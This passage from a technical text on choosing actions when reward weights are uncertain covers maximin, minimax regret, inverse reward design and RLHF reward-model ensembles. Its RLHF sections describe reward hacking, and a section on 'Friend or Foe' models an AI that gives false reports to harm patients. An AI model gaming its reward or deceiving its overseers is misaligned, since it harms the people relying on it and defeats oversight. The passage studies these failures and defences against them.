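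They also compared these sets with a single fixed-weight score by simulating patients with different preferences. When the treatments had opposite effects on the two outcomes for many patients, a score with slightly wrong weights could do nearly as badly as always choosing the worst treatment from the set. The sets did better when the clinician chose the best treatment offered 75% of the time. This comparison favours sets only if clinicians can judge their patients' preferences that well, which the simulation assumed.

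### Consistency across time

Philosophers have debated sequences like X followed by Y in terms of imprecise probabilities and incomplete preferences. Adam Elga's *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010) describes two bets on an uncertain claim. Bet A loses $10 if the claim is true and wins $15 if it is false. Bet B wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5. Bet A has a negative expected payoff if the claim's probability is above 0.6, and bet B does if the probability is below 0.4. Someone whose range of probabilities extends beyond both limits could therefore defensibly refuse each bet and miss the guaranteed $5. Elga concludes that a rational person needs a single probability. The equivalent conclusion here would be that she needs a single weight vector.

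A *money pump* is a similar example involving trades. A patient who has X = (10, 0) swaps it for Y = (0, 10), since neither dominates the other. She then swaps Y for (9, 0), which is also defensible but leaves her with something strictly worse than X.

Fixing w for the whole sequence prevents both problems, but somebody has to choose w at the start, and the plan then ignores real changes of mind. If the patient starts with w = 0.8 and later moves to 0.2, the original plan still gives her X at the second step, even though by her new weights X is worth only 2 and Y is worth 8.

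A more flexible remedy is to let her choose freely at first and then keep only the weights that fit her choice. If she picks X, w must be at least 0.6, which rules out Y at the second step. In the money pump, swapping X for Y means w is at most 0.5, while swapping Y for (9, 0) requires w to be at least 0.526, so the adviser would not offer the last trade. As long as some weight vector makes every choice so far the best one, her sequence is also best for that vector. This doesn't cover the earlier example with two equally likely states, because the patient never makes both choices, so neither can restrict the other.

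Ruth Chang's *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will* (2013) gives this remedy some support. It argues that people can create new reasons for themselves by committing to something. If choosing X is a commitment to the first feature, it makes sense for later choices to respect it. But the patient may have picked X because it was a pill and Z was an injection, in which case the adviser would be inferring her weights from a choice that had nothing to do with them.

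A deeper objection to removing Y is that once she has chosen X, she can no longer get (12, 12). Her remaining totals are (20, 0), (10, 10) and (16, 6), and none of them dominates (10, 10). If she now cares mostly about the second feature, Y is her best option. Refusing it because of a plan that is no longer available looks like honouring a sunk cost.

Edward McClennen's *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) defends *resolute choice*, which means sticking to a good plan even when a later choice, taken alone, would favour something else. Suppose the patient in the example knows that w will fall from 0.8 to 0.2. By her early weights, X beats Z by 8 to 6 at the first step, whatever she does later. By her later weights, Y beats Z by 8 to 6 at the second step, whatever she did earlier. So she chooses X and then Y, even though she foresaw the change. This is worth 10 in total by either set of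 weights, while resolutely choosing Z twice would be worth 12. Her earlier and later selves are in a prisoner's dilemma, and both would gain from a binding agreement to choose Z. Two doctors with different priorities who treat the same patient in turn could face the same problem.

She could also accept the result as a consequence of changing her mind. Whether it is a loss depends on what the features measure. If they measure comfort during each period, it seems reasonable to judge each period by the weights she had at the time. X and Y are then each worth 8 when she takes them, for a total of 16, compared with 12 for choosing Z twice, so X followed by Y is the better sequence. If the features measure lasting results, such as the symptoms and body weight recorded at the end of the CATIE trial, she has to live with the total, and (10, 10) from X and Y is worse than (12, 12) from Z twice under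 any weights she might have.

The right remedy therefore depends on why the weights are uncertain. If the patient has stable weights that nobody has measured, choosing X and then Y must include a mistake. It is then sensible to restrict her later options based on her earlier choices, provided that she can correct a choice the adviser misread. If her weights really change, the adviser should leave Y available and show her the totals for each pair of choices before she makes the first one. She can then commit to Z twice if she expects to change her mind.

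## Choosing one action by average or worst-case reward

An adviser can leave the final choice to the patient, but a program that controls a drug pump has to deliver one dose, even if nobody has settled how to weigh side effects against efficacy. Three common rules select a single option when we know only that the weights lie in a set W.

The *expected-value* rule needs a probability distribution over W. It picks the option with the highest average weighted value, E[w·V].

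*Maximin* needs no probabilities. It picks the option whose lowest weighted value over W is highest.

A *spread penalty* subtracts a multiple k of the standard deviation of the weighted value from its average:

E[w·V] − k·SD(w·V).

Some versions subtract a multiple of the variance instead.

Suppose that every w between 0 and 1 is equally likely for the patient choosing among the five treatments.

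| Treatment | Average | Lowest value | Standard deviation | Average − 0.1 × SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 = (1, 9) | 5 | 1 | 2.31 | 4.77 |
| a2 = (9, 1) | 5 | 1 | 2.31 | 4.77 |
| a3 = (4.9, 4.9) | 4.9 | 4.9 | 0 | 4.9 |
| a4 = (4.6, 4.6) | 4.6 | 4.6 | 0 | 4.6 |
| a5 = (0.5, 8.5) | 4.5 | 0.5 | 2.31 | 4.27 |

Actions a1 and a2 tie under the average rule, each with an average reward of 5. Maximin picks a3. The spread penalty also picks a3 once k exceeds about 0.043, because a3's average reward is only 0.1 lower than theirs, while its standard deviation is 2.31 lower.

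### Averaging over weights means using the average weights

A treatment's value vector V doesn't depend on w, so

E[w·V] = E[w]·V.

The average rule therefore needs only the mean weight vector. This also holds for policies, so a planner can solve one ordinary MDP with the mean weights. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, point out that this ignores all uncertainty about the weights. A patient who is known to weigh both features equally gets the same recommendation as a patient whose weights are completely unknown.

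The shortcut assumes that nobody will learn more about w before the choice. If the patient could learn her w first and then take the better of a1 and a2, her average score would be 7, so asking first can raise her score a lot.

A uniform distribution over the weights isn't neutral either. Its mean gives the features equal weights, so the option it favours depends on the features' units, as with the traveller's two routes.

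### A safe choice that is never best

Maximin and the spread penalty both pick treatment a3 as a hedge, although at every weight either a1 or a2 scores at least 0.1 higher. This can happen because a1 and a2 have their lowest scores at different weights.

If lotteries are allowed, both rules prefer a fair coin toss between a1 and a2, whose expected score is 5 at every weight. More generally, when W is a polytope and the agent may randomize, the minimax theorem implies that every maximin choice is best under at least one weight vector. Neither rule accounts for the risk from the coin toss itself.

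Unlike maximin, the spread penalty can pick an option that is worse than another at every weight. Suppose a new treatment scores (5, 9). Its weighted value lies between 5 and 9, so it beats a3 at every weight. Its average is 7 and its standard deviation is about 1.15. With k = 2, the penalty rule gives it a score of 4.69 and picks a3 instead. An analyst who uses a spread penalty should therefore remove dominated options first.

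### The choice of zero

Adding 10 to the first feature of every treatment raises each weighted value by 10w. Comparisons between treatments at any given w stay the same, but the maximin choice changes.

| Treatment | New value vector | Lowest value | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | (11, 9) | 9 | 0.58 |
| a2 | (19, 1) | 1 | 5.20 |
| a3 | (14.9, 4.9) | 4.9 | 2.89 |
| a4 | (14.6, 4.6) | 4.6 | 2.89 |
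| a5 | (10.5, 8.5) | 8.5 | 0.58 |

Maximin now picks a1. So does the spread penalty for any positive k, because a1 ties for the highest average and has the smallest spread. Adding 10 to the second feature instead would make both rules pick a2. The average rule is unaffected, since every average rises by the same 5 points.

This matters because the zero point of a feature is usually arbitrary. "Freedom from side effects" could be zero for the worst drug on the list or for the worst drug ever sold. Without a fixed zero, an option's worst-case reward means little on its own.

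The usual fix is to compare each option with a *baseline* at the same weight and maximize the lowest value of w·(V − V_baseline), so that any shift cancels. The baseline always scores zero, so another option can replace it only by beating it at every weight. With the patient's current drug as the baseline, maximin keeps her on it if she is taking a1, a2 or a3, but moves her to a1 if she is taking a5. Favoring the current drug is reasonable when it is known to be tolerable, but hard to defend when it was an arbitrary first try. Comparing each option with the best one available at each weight instead gives minimax regret.

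### Inverse reward design

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues needed a baseline for a robot whose designer had left something out of its reward function. In their example, Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She writes a reward function and tests it on maps of dirt and grass, but the robot later meets lava, which the function doesn't mention.

Inverse reward design treats her reward function as evidence about what she wants, to be read in light of the maps she had in mind. Let φ̃ be the average feature totals that her reward function produces on the training maps. The probability that the true weights are w is then proportional to

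P(w) · exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w).

Here P(w) is the prior probability, β measures how good a designer Alice is, and Z(w) adds up the same exponential for all the other reward functions she could have written. No behaviour on the training maps touches lava, so the weight on lava has no effect on exp(β w·φ̃) or on Z(w). Her reward function therefore provides no evidence about that weight, and the robot's uncertainty about it stays the same as in the prior.

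A small example shows why the robot also needs a cautious rule. Suppose a shortcut crosses one square of lava, a detour loses 2 points, and the weight on lava could be anything from −10 to 10 with equal probability. The shortcut averages 0 and the detour −2, so the average rule sends the robot through the lava. Maximin picks the detour, because its worst score is −2 and the shortcut's is −10. But if the analyst measures scores relative to the shortcut, the shortcut scores 0 at every weight and the detour scores as low as −12, so maximin sends the robot through the lava too.

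Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three baselines:

- The initial state. A very uncertain robot then tends to stay where it is.
- The training totals φ̃. The robot then falls back on behaviour like that on the training maps.
- The logarithm of a sum over all possible paths, which is larger at weights where more reward is available. This favours paths that do well relative to the alternatives under every weight.

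The training totals worked best. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this was because the test maps resembled the training maps, so the robot could usually find a familiar kind of path. They expect the best baseline to vary by situation.

They also had to decide whether to take the worst case once for a whole path or separately at each step, which is more conservative. In the earlier example with two choices, X = (10, 0) followed by Y = (0, 10) totals (10, 10), which is worth 10 at every weight. Its step-by-step worst case is 0 + 0 because the weight can change between steps. But the step-by-step version was much more reliable in their tests. The robot had a limited sample of weight vectors, and a worst case for a whole path requires one sampled vector that gives every terrain a low reward.

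In the main experiment, the researchers counted how often the robot entered lava on test maps that were 5% lava. When each terrain had its own sensor, a robot using inverse reward design reliably avoided the lava. It also did well when it had only 50 raw measurements per square and no lava detector. It did worse when Alice's reward function used a classifier's labels of dirt, grass and target. Those labels are a non-linear function of the raw measurements, which made it harder for the robot to find a linear reward that matched the intended behaviour and to estimate how uncertain that reward was.

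The same caution makes the robot avoid an unfamiliar square even if it holds a pot of gold, because the square's worst case looks as bad to the robot as lava's. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest using the robot's uncertainty to decide what to ask the designer.

### Ensembles of reward models

Developers of language models have a similar problem. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a program fits a *reward model* to their choices, and further training adjusts the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that a reward model that is accurate on average can still fail because training concentrates on answers whose scores are too high, which turns small errors into large losses. This is a form of *reward hacking*, in which a system earns a high measured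 reward without doing what its designers wanted.

One defence is to train several reward models and treat each as a guess at the true reward, much as each w in W is a guess at the true weights. The guesses can differ a lot. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings, and the models gave widely varying scores to one correct answer about who created Superman.

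Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the three rules are special cases of one formula. They replace an answer's uncertain reward r with

−β log E[exp(−r/β)].

This is the lowest value an adversary can reach by shifting the probabilities towards low rewards, when a penalty for the shift is added to the average reward. When β is very large, the penalty prevents any shift and the formula gives the original average. As β approaches zero, it gives the lowest reward in the ensemble. If the rewards follow a normal distribution, it equals the average minus the variance divided by 2β.

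For the treatments with w uniform, a3 scores highest under the exact formula whenever β is below about 27. At β = 0.5, a1 scores about 2.4 under the exact formula but −0.33 under the variance version, which is lower than a1 scores at any weight. The variance version can also rank a dominated option above one that dominates it, which the exact formula never does. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance version for the usual ensembles of three to ten models, because that is too few to estimate the distribution's shape well. Even the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71% with five models.

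Reward models have no natural zero either, because a comparison shows only which of two answers is better. Suppose one model scores every answer to some question 10 points lower than the other models do. A worst-case rule then uses only that model's scores. *Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization* (2025) avoids this by maximizing the new policy's lead over a reference policy under the least favourable reward model that fits the data. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) likewise measures its uncertainty penalty from a reference point.

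### When caution helped

Banerjee and colleagues also use a reference policy, the language model before training. Their method penalizes moving away from the reference on answers whose reward is uncertain. Their first example has three options with noisy reward estimates, one much noisier than the others. Ordinary optimization did worse than picking at random in 39% of simulations, compared with 0.15% when the optimization took the noise into account.

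They then trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, 80 times with each method, using the average of their ten reward models as the reward. They treated a separate, larger reward model as the true reward. Ordinary training left the model worse than before in 29% of runs, compared with 5% for the cautious method. The average true reward was 0.31 with ordinary training and 0.34 with the cautious method, which is not a significant difference.

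In six further tests on two other models, the share of bad runs fell by 5 to 29 percentage points. Those tests are weaker evidence because the training reward had no systematic error to exploit. A language model gave each answer a range of scores, the training reward was a random draw from that range, and the "true" reward was its midpoint, so the errors averaged zero by construction.

The method helps most when some rewards are much noisier than others. When scores could range from 1 to 100, the variance of results was about 4.5 times lower with the cautious method than with ordinary training. When scores could range only from 1 to 10, the uncertainty was more even across answers and the ratio fell to 1.8. If every answer is equally uncertain, a penalty for uncertainty does not favor any of them.

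Other methods generate several answers and select the one with the highest *lower confidence bound*, a pessimistic estimate of its reward. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proves that a suitable form of pessimism strictly improves on choosing the highest estimate when rewards are weighted sums of normally distributed features. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025), the guarantee for such a rule needs good data only about the best answer. This requirement is mild when good answers resemble those in the data, but if the best answer is unusual, its lower bound will be poor and the rule will pass it over, just as the robot passes over the gold.

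### When caution failed or only cost performance

An ensemble reveals only errors on which its members disagree. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out what happens when the errors are correlated. If J judges have errors with variance σ² and average correlation ρ, the error of their average score has variance

σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

With a correlation of 0.5, ten judges are worth about 1.8 independent ones, and no number of judges is worth more than two.

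Errors that all judges share can't be detected from the scores alone. Suppose every judge overrates long answers by 2 points. Accurate judges would give the same scores if long answers really were 2 points better. A variance penalty doesn't correct the error because the judges agree, and using the lowest score doesn't help because it is inflated too. Detecting the error requires an outside check. Afrin and Shihab add that random noise in that check looks exactly like an error the judges share, so they recommend two independent checks.

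Choosing by average score can lose more true quality when there are more answers to choose from. Afrin and Shihab consider a program that generates K answers and keeps the one with the highest average score. They show that the expected loss in true quality is at most 2√(2v log K), where v limits how widely the average score's error can vary. Going from 16 answers to 256 raises this bound by 41%, though the actual loss may be much smaller.

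Taking the lowest score can do worse than taking the average. Hahami and colleagues cite such a result by Eisenstein and colleagues for ensembles that were too small or too correlated. They explain that the worst-case rule ignores every score except the minimum. One unreliable model can therefore cause good answers to be rejected by giving them low scores. Ensembles also take more computation to train and run, as *UMM-RM* (2025) notes.

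Some evidence is hard to classify as protection or lost performance. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) divides each action's estimated value by a number that grows with disagreement among five value estimates and three simulated annotators. The test was a 10 × 10 grid with a goal worth 10 points and three trap squares that gave points even though the designer didn't want the agent there. The table covers the last 100 episodes.

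| Method | Trap visits | Measured reward per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Standard agent (DQN) | 4,290 | 165.9 |
| Penalty on unfamiliar actions (CQL) | 4,367 | 169.0 |
| Limits on declared costs (CPO) | 4,301 | 166.4 |
| Limits on policy changes (TRPO) | 4,359 | 168.7 |
| Singha's discount | 274 | 1.2 |

The three established methods limit other kinds of error and take the reward as given, and they didn't reduce trap visits at all. Singha's discount removed 94% of the visits, and the measured reward had to fall because each trap gave 4 points. But the remaining visits should have brought in about 11 points per episode, before any points for reaching the goal. The average was only 1.2, so it is doubtful that the agent reached the goal often, and the drop in trap visits is much less impressive if it didn't.

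The discount makes an uncertain action less attractive when its value is positive, but more attractive when its value is negative. For example, dividing −10 by 2 gives −5, which beats a certain −6. Singha's guarantees assume that values are non-negative and that reward errors are larger where uncertainty is larger. A shared error violates the second assumption.

### Uncertain rewards and uncertain transitions

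All of these rules deal with uncertainty about what results are worth. An agent may also be unsure what its actions will lead to. Researchers usually call methods for this second problem *robust reinforcement learning*. These methods look for policies that do well under a range of plausible transition probabilities.

When only the weights are uncertain, each policy's value vector is known and only its weighted value is in doubt, whereas uncertain transitions put the value vector itself in doubt. Treatment a3 has a worst case of 4.9 over all weights, but maximin over W offers no protection if the model of patient response is wrong and a3 really gives (2, 2). Asking the patient about her priorities narrows W but gives no information about how the drug works, which a clinical trial would test without narrowing W.

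Hahami and colleagues note that when a language model writes an answer, the transitions are certain, since adding a word to a text always gives the same longer text. The uncertainty is therefore about the reward. A robot near lava can be uncertain about both the reward and the transitions, because it may not know how bad lava is or how likely its wheels are to slip.

### When the AI's alignment is unknown

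A designer may know exactly what she wants but not what an AI system will pursue. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2026) model a hospital that can let an AI choose which patients get a risky treatment. Each patient counts as 1 if treated and helped, −1 if treated and harmed, and 0 if untreated. The hospital knows the share p of each age group that the treatment would help, but not which patients. The AI either maximizes or minimizes the hospital's total.

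The hospital can ignore the AI and treat everyone in a group or no one, whichever is better, or it can fix the share of patients treated at p and let the AI pick them. In the best case, the patients' data identify exactly whom the treatment would help, and the AI treats those people. In the worst case, the data are just as informative, but the AI uses them to treat as many of the wrong people as possible.

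| Age group | Share helped | Ignore the AI | Rely on it: best case | Rely on it: worst case | Stop relying above this weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–39 | 52% | 0.04 | 0.52 | −0.44 | 0.96 |
| 40–75 | 70% | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.71 |
| Over 75 | 10% | 0 | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.56 |

In each group, relying on the AI raises the best case by as much as it lowers the worst. For the youngest group, both changes are 0.48. The frontier of achievable best-case and worst-case pairs is therefore a straight line with slope −1. If the hospital maximizes a weighted average of the two cases, a rule Leonid Hurwicz proposed in 1951, it should ignore the AI when the worst case gets more than half the weight and rely on it fully when the worst case gets less. Partial reliance is never strictly better. Maximin puts all the weight on the worst case, so a hospital using it always ignores the AI.

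The hospital can improve the ratio of possible gain to possible loss by limiting what the AI's data could reveal. Suppose it gives the AI only data that might prove the treatment will help someone over 75 but can't push anyone's estimated chance of benefit below 5%. The hospital then fixes the treatment rate at about 5.3%. The best case is a gain of 0.053 and the worst is a loss of 0.047. Both are about half their former size, but the gain now exceeds the loss. For groups that the treatment usually helps, Fudenberg and Liang show that the hospital should instead limit how conclusively the data can show that treatment will succeed.

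The last column of the table gives a threshold for the weight on the worst case. If the hospital's weight is above this threshold, it should stop relying on the AI, even with the best choice of data. The threshold is highest for the youngest group, where the hospital's own information is least useful because the treatment helps about half the patients.

Fixing the number of treatments matters too. In an earlier version of *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) let the AI report who was likely to benefit, and the hospital acted on the report. If the treatment helps 40% of patients, a hostile AI could give a false report that is consistent with this known figure and leads the hospital to treat the other 60%, for a total of −0.6. If the hospital always treats exactly 40% of patients, the worst possible total is −0.4.

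The model allows only a fully aligned AI or a fully hostile one, and the hospital chooses once, so it can't learn from early results. The weight on the worst case is not the probability that the AI is hostile. A hospital that thinks sabotage very unlikely may still give the worst case a large weight because it also fears that the data are misleading. Fudenberg and Liang leave the choice of weight to the hospital.

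## Choosing one action by its largest possible regret

Maximin can switch treatments when an analyst merely moves a feature's zero point. Minimax regret avoids this by measuring how far each option falls short of the best one available.

The *regret* of option a under weight vector w is the value lost by not choosing the best option for w:

Reg(a, w) = max over b of w·b − w·a.

The *maximum regret* of a is its largest regret over the feasible weights:

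MR(a) = max over w in W of Reg(a, w).

The *minimax regret* rule picks the option with the smallest maximum regret.

*Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty* (2012) uses this definition for a system that decides on behalf of a user whose utility function it knows only imprecisely. We can picture the rule as a game in which the chooser names an option, then an imaginary adversary names the weights in W that maximize the loss from that option. The adversary represents the search for the worst case.

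| Treatment | Regret at w = 0 | Regret at w = 0.5 | Regret at w = 1 | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 = (1, 9) | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| a2 = (9, 1) | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| a3 = (4.9, 4.9) | 4.1 | 0.1 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| a4 = (4.6, 4.6) | 4.4 | 0.4 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| a5 = (0.5, 8.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Coin toss between a1 and a2 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Among the single treatments, a3 has the smallest maximum regret. The best available value is a maximum of linear functions of w, so each option's regret is convex in w. A convex function on a polytope reaches its maximum at a corner, so checking the two ends of W is enough to find each option's maximum regret.

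The coin toss does slightly better than a3, but its regret of 4 is an average. Once the coin lands, the patient gets either a1 or a2, and the regret could be 8.

Randomizing makes more sense for a health service that treats many people. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) considers cases where the data don't show whether a treatment helps or harms on average, because unrecorded factors may have influenced who received it. Suppose the average effect lies between −2 and 6. Treating everyone could lose 2 per patient, and treating no one could lose 6. Treating a random 75% of patients would lose at most 1.5 per patient on average.

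### Zero points, units and lava

Adding 10 to the first feature of every treatment made maximin switch to a1. This change leaves every regret the same, because at each weight it raises all the treatments' values by the same amount, so a3 still has the smallest maximum regret.

The choice of units can still change which action the rule picks. Suppose an analyst measures efficacy in units half as large, so that a1 becomes (1, 18), a2 becomes (9, 2) and a3 becomes (4.9, 9.8). W is still the whole interval from 0 to 1, which allows every possible trade-off. But a3's maximum regret is now 8.2 and a1's is still 8, so the rule picks a1. The rule compares a loss at one weight with a loss at another, and the units determine which loss is larger. Dominance doesn't have this problem because it compares options only at the same weight.

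Minimax regret can also be less cautious than maximin. In the earlier robot example, a shortcut crosses lava whose weight could be anything from −10 to 10, and a detour loses 2 points. If lava is worth −10, the shortcut's regret is 8. If lava is worth 10, the detour's regret is 12. The rule therefore sends the robot through the lava, because it counts a missed gain as much as a loss of the same size. A designer who knows that lava is never valuable should limit the weight to between −10 and 0. The detour's maximum regret then falls to 2, and the robot takes it.

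### How a new option can reverse the choice

The main objection to minimax regret is that the choice between two options can depend on a third option that nobody chooses. Let b1 = (8, 0), b2 = (2, 4) and b3 = (0, 9), where w can again be anywhere from 0 to 1.

| Option | Maximum regret without b3 | Maximum regret with b3 |
|---|---|---|
| b1 = (8, 0) | 4 | 9 |
| b2 = (2, 4) | 6 | 6 |
| b3 = (0, 9) | not available | 8 |

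Without b3, the rule picks b1. With b3 on the list, it picks b2.

This violates *independence of irrelevant options*, the premise that if someone would pick b1 from a list, adding an option she doesn't pick should not make her switch to b2. The premise is plausible because adding b3 doesn't change what b1 or b2 would give her, or how much she values either feature. A company that sells b2 could also exploit the rule by putting b3 on the market.

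When only two options are available, the rule chooses b1 over b2, b3 over b1, and b3 over b2. Yet it chooses b2 when all three are available, even though b2 loses to each of the others.

Lotteries don't remove the problem. With only b1 and b2 available, the best lottery gives b1 a 60% chance. Adding a third option that scores (0, 5) lowers b1's chance to 50%, even though the third option gets zero probability.

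One reply is that b3 is relevant to someone who wants to limit her regret, because adding it raises the largest possible regret of choosing b1 from 4 to 9. But this reply assumes she should care about the gap between what she gets and what she could have had. If w turns out to be 0, b1 is worth nothing to her whether or not b3 exists.

A new option can change the regrets of the others only if it beats them all at some weight in W, because regret depends on the list only through the best value at each weight. Adding a dominated option therefore has no effect. Here, b3 is a serious candidate because it is the best option whenever w is below about 0.53.

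Other rules satisfy the premise but have drawbacks. Maximin picks b2 with or without b3, but its choice depends on the zero point. The average rule with uniform w picks b1 when b3 is unavailable and b3 when it is available, which is consistent with the premise, but the rule requires probabilities over the weights.

Regan and Boutilier trace the rule to the statistician Leonard Savage and note that he suggested it without endorsing it.

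The objection seems strongest when the list is arbitrary, such as the products a shop happens to stock. It is weaker when the problem fixes the list, as when a robot's abilities determine every policy it could follow. An analyst can also rerun the rule with one option removed at a time. If removing an unchosen option changes the recommendation, the user should know before accepting it.

### Regret for policies

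Regan and Boutilier apply the rule to an *imprecise-reward MDP*, in which the transition probabilities are known but the reward function r is known only to lie in a polytope. They again describe a policy by its occupancy frequencies f, so its value is r·f. The problem is then to

minimize δ

subject to r·g − r·f ≤ δ for every policy g and every feasible reward function r,

where f must be the occupancy frequencies of some policy. That last condition is linear: the discounted time in each state has to match the chance of starting there plus the discounted arrivals from other states.

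Minimizing maximum regret at each step may not minimize it over the whole problem. Suppose an agent chooses twice, without discounting, from White's three actions, which earn (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). At a single step, the third action has the smallest maximum regret, 2 compared with 3 for each of the others. But repeating it earns (2, 2), with a maximum regret of 4, while taking the first action and then the second earns (3, 3), with a maximum regret of 3. The one-step calculation fails because it lets the adversary use different weights at each step. Regan and Boutilier therefore make the adversary commit to one reward function for the whole problem.

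Their program has infinitely many constraints. For any f and g, the loss is largest at a corner of the polytope, so it would be enough to include each corner with its best policy. Even that can be far too many, so they add constraints only as needed, a method called *constraint generation*:

1. Start with a short list of reward functions, each paired with its best policy. The list may be empty.
2. Solve the *master program*, which finds the policy f with the smallest maximum regret against the pairs on the list. This regret is a lower bound on the true minimax regret, because the adversary has only the listed pairs to choose from.
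3. Find the reward function and policy that give f its largest regret when the adversary can choose freely. This regret is an upper bound.
4. If the two bounds are equal, stop. Otherwise, add the new pair to the list and return to step 2.

In the treatment example, suppose the list starts with one pair, w = 0 and its best treatment, a1. The master program selects a1, with a regret of 0. The adversary then adds w = 1 and a2, against which a1 has a regret of 8. With both pairs on the list, the master program selects a lottery that gives a1 and a2 equal probability. The lottery's largest regret is 4, whether or not the adversary is limited to the list, so the algorithm stops.

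The master program is a linear program, and step 3 takes most of the time. The adversary chooses both r and g, so the product r·g is not linear. Regan and Boutilier turn this step into a mixed-integer program with 0-or-1 variables that record whether the adversary's policy takes each action in each state. As in Milani Fard and Pineau's program, a large constant switches off the constraints for actions that the policy doesn't take.

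They tested the algorithm on 20 random problems with ten states, five actions and 50 separately bounded rewards. The gap between the bounds shrank quickly at first, so stopping early still gives a useful policy. The time needed for exact computation grew faster than the number of states, and they consider the exact version feasible only for small problems.

### Where the difficulty comes from

Oh and Kim credit Xu and Mannor (2009) with proving that computing a minimax-regret policy under uncertain rewards is NP-hard, but many problems with unknown weights on a few features are much easier.

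A policy's regret is also largest at a corner of W, because the best achievable value is again a maximum of linear functions. If W has only a few corners, the planner can solve the MDP at each one and then run a single linear program to find the policy, possibly random, with the smallest maximum regret. This requires solving two MDPs when there are two features, and three when there are three features with a known order of importance. But in Regan and Boutilier's random problems, 50 separate bounds create 2⁵⁰ corners, or more than 10¹⁵.

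Requiring a deterministic policy also makes the problem hard, even with finitely many possible models. Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* by encoding 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of clauses. Each clause becomes an MDP, each variable becomes a state, and the two actions in that state set the variable to true or false. The agent earns 1 if its choices satisfy the clause. Any single clause can be satisfied, so the best value in each MDP is 1, and a policy with zero regret in all of them satisfies every clause. The MDPs in this proof differ in their transitions, so the proof doesn't directly cover problems where only the rewards are uncertain.

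Lutz and colleagues also give an exact search for the best deterministic policy. It fixes or forbids one action at a time. After each restriction, it solves every possible MDP separately and records the largest loss. This loss is a lower bound on maximum regret, because a single policy has to be used in all the MDPs. If the bound is no lower than the maximum regret of the best policy found so far, the search abandons that branch.

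The table compares the search with two alternatives under a five-minute time limit. The simple method solves each model separately and keeps the policy with the smallest maximum regret across all the models. Ahmed and colleagues proposed the mixed-integer program in 2013.

| Problem | States | Possible models | Simple method | Mixed-integer program | Lutz and colleagues' search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
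| Machine maintenance | 501 | 18 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Disaster rescue | 32 | 12 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Larger disaster rescue | 100 | 20 | 1.58 | 9.28 | 1.06 |
| Taxi | 501 | 6 | 21.3 | 21.3 | 12.5 |

The search proved its policy optimal in every row except the larger rescue problem, taking 9 seconds for maintenance and 197 seconds for the taxi. It proved optimality in nine of the 13 test problems, compared with three for the mixed-integer program.

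The maintenance problem is the closest to this topic, since its uncertainty is about the costs of labour and materials. The simple method found an optimal policy for it in about a second, and did the same on the two smaller maintenance problems. The exact search only proved that these policies were optimal. But on the taxi problem, the simple method's maximum regret was 70% higher than the lowest achievable.

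### Approximations and their guarantees

Regan and Boutilier speed up step 3 by letting the 0-or-1 variables take fractional values. The solution still contains a feasible reward function, and solving the MDP for it gives the adversary a valid reply, though perhaps not the most damaging one. In tests on random problems, the average error in minimax regret was well under 10%, and the error in maximum regret didn't grow with the number of states. They also used this version to divide three units of computing resources between two servers whose demand changes over time. This problem has 90 states and ten actions, and each computation took less than three seconds.

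A shortcut of this kind weakens the adversary, so the reported regret can be too low. An agent that relies on the figure as a guarantee should run the exact version of step 3 once on its final policy. That gives the policy's true maximum regret, though another policy might have been slightly better.

Another approach starts from a list of potentially optimal policies. A complete list always contains the adversary's best reply, so Regan and Boutilier can replace the mixed-integer program with one small linear program per policy. Finding the policies takes most of the time, but a partial list is often enough. Oh and Kim measured how long two methods took to bring the error in minimax regret below 1%, with a limit of 20 minutes.

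| States | Reward dimensions | Potentially optimal policies | Random lines: time | Random lines: policies used | πWitness: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 | 31 | 0.3 seconds | 14 | 2.6 seconds |
| 32 | 3 | 716 | 4.0 seconds | 164 | Not reached |
| 64 | 3 | 1,252 | 26.2 seconds | 457 | Not reached |
| 64 | 4 | 10,697 | 32.5 seconds | 842 | Not reached |

In the last row, 8% of the policies were enough. A partial list also weakens the adversary, but if the list comes with a bound on its largest loss, as Regan and Boutilier's do, a policy's true maximum regret is at most its regret against the list plus that bound.

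*Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2020) returns to working backwards step by step. The method is exact if the uncertainty at each step is independent of the others. Unknown weights break this condition because the same w applies throughout. The paper therefore also plans over blocks of several steps, which keeps w fixed within each block but lets it change between blocks. This approximation can be poor. In Lutz and colleagues' taxi test, a version with three-step blocks had a maximum regret of 38.9, about three times the optimum.

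### Regret in recent AI training

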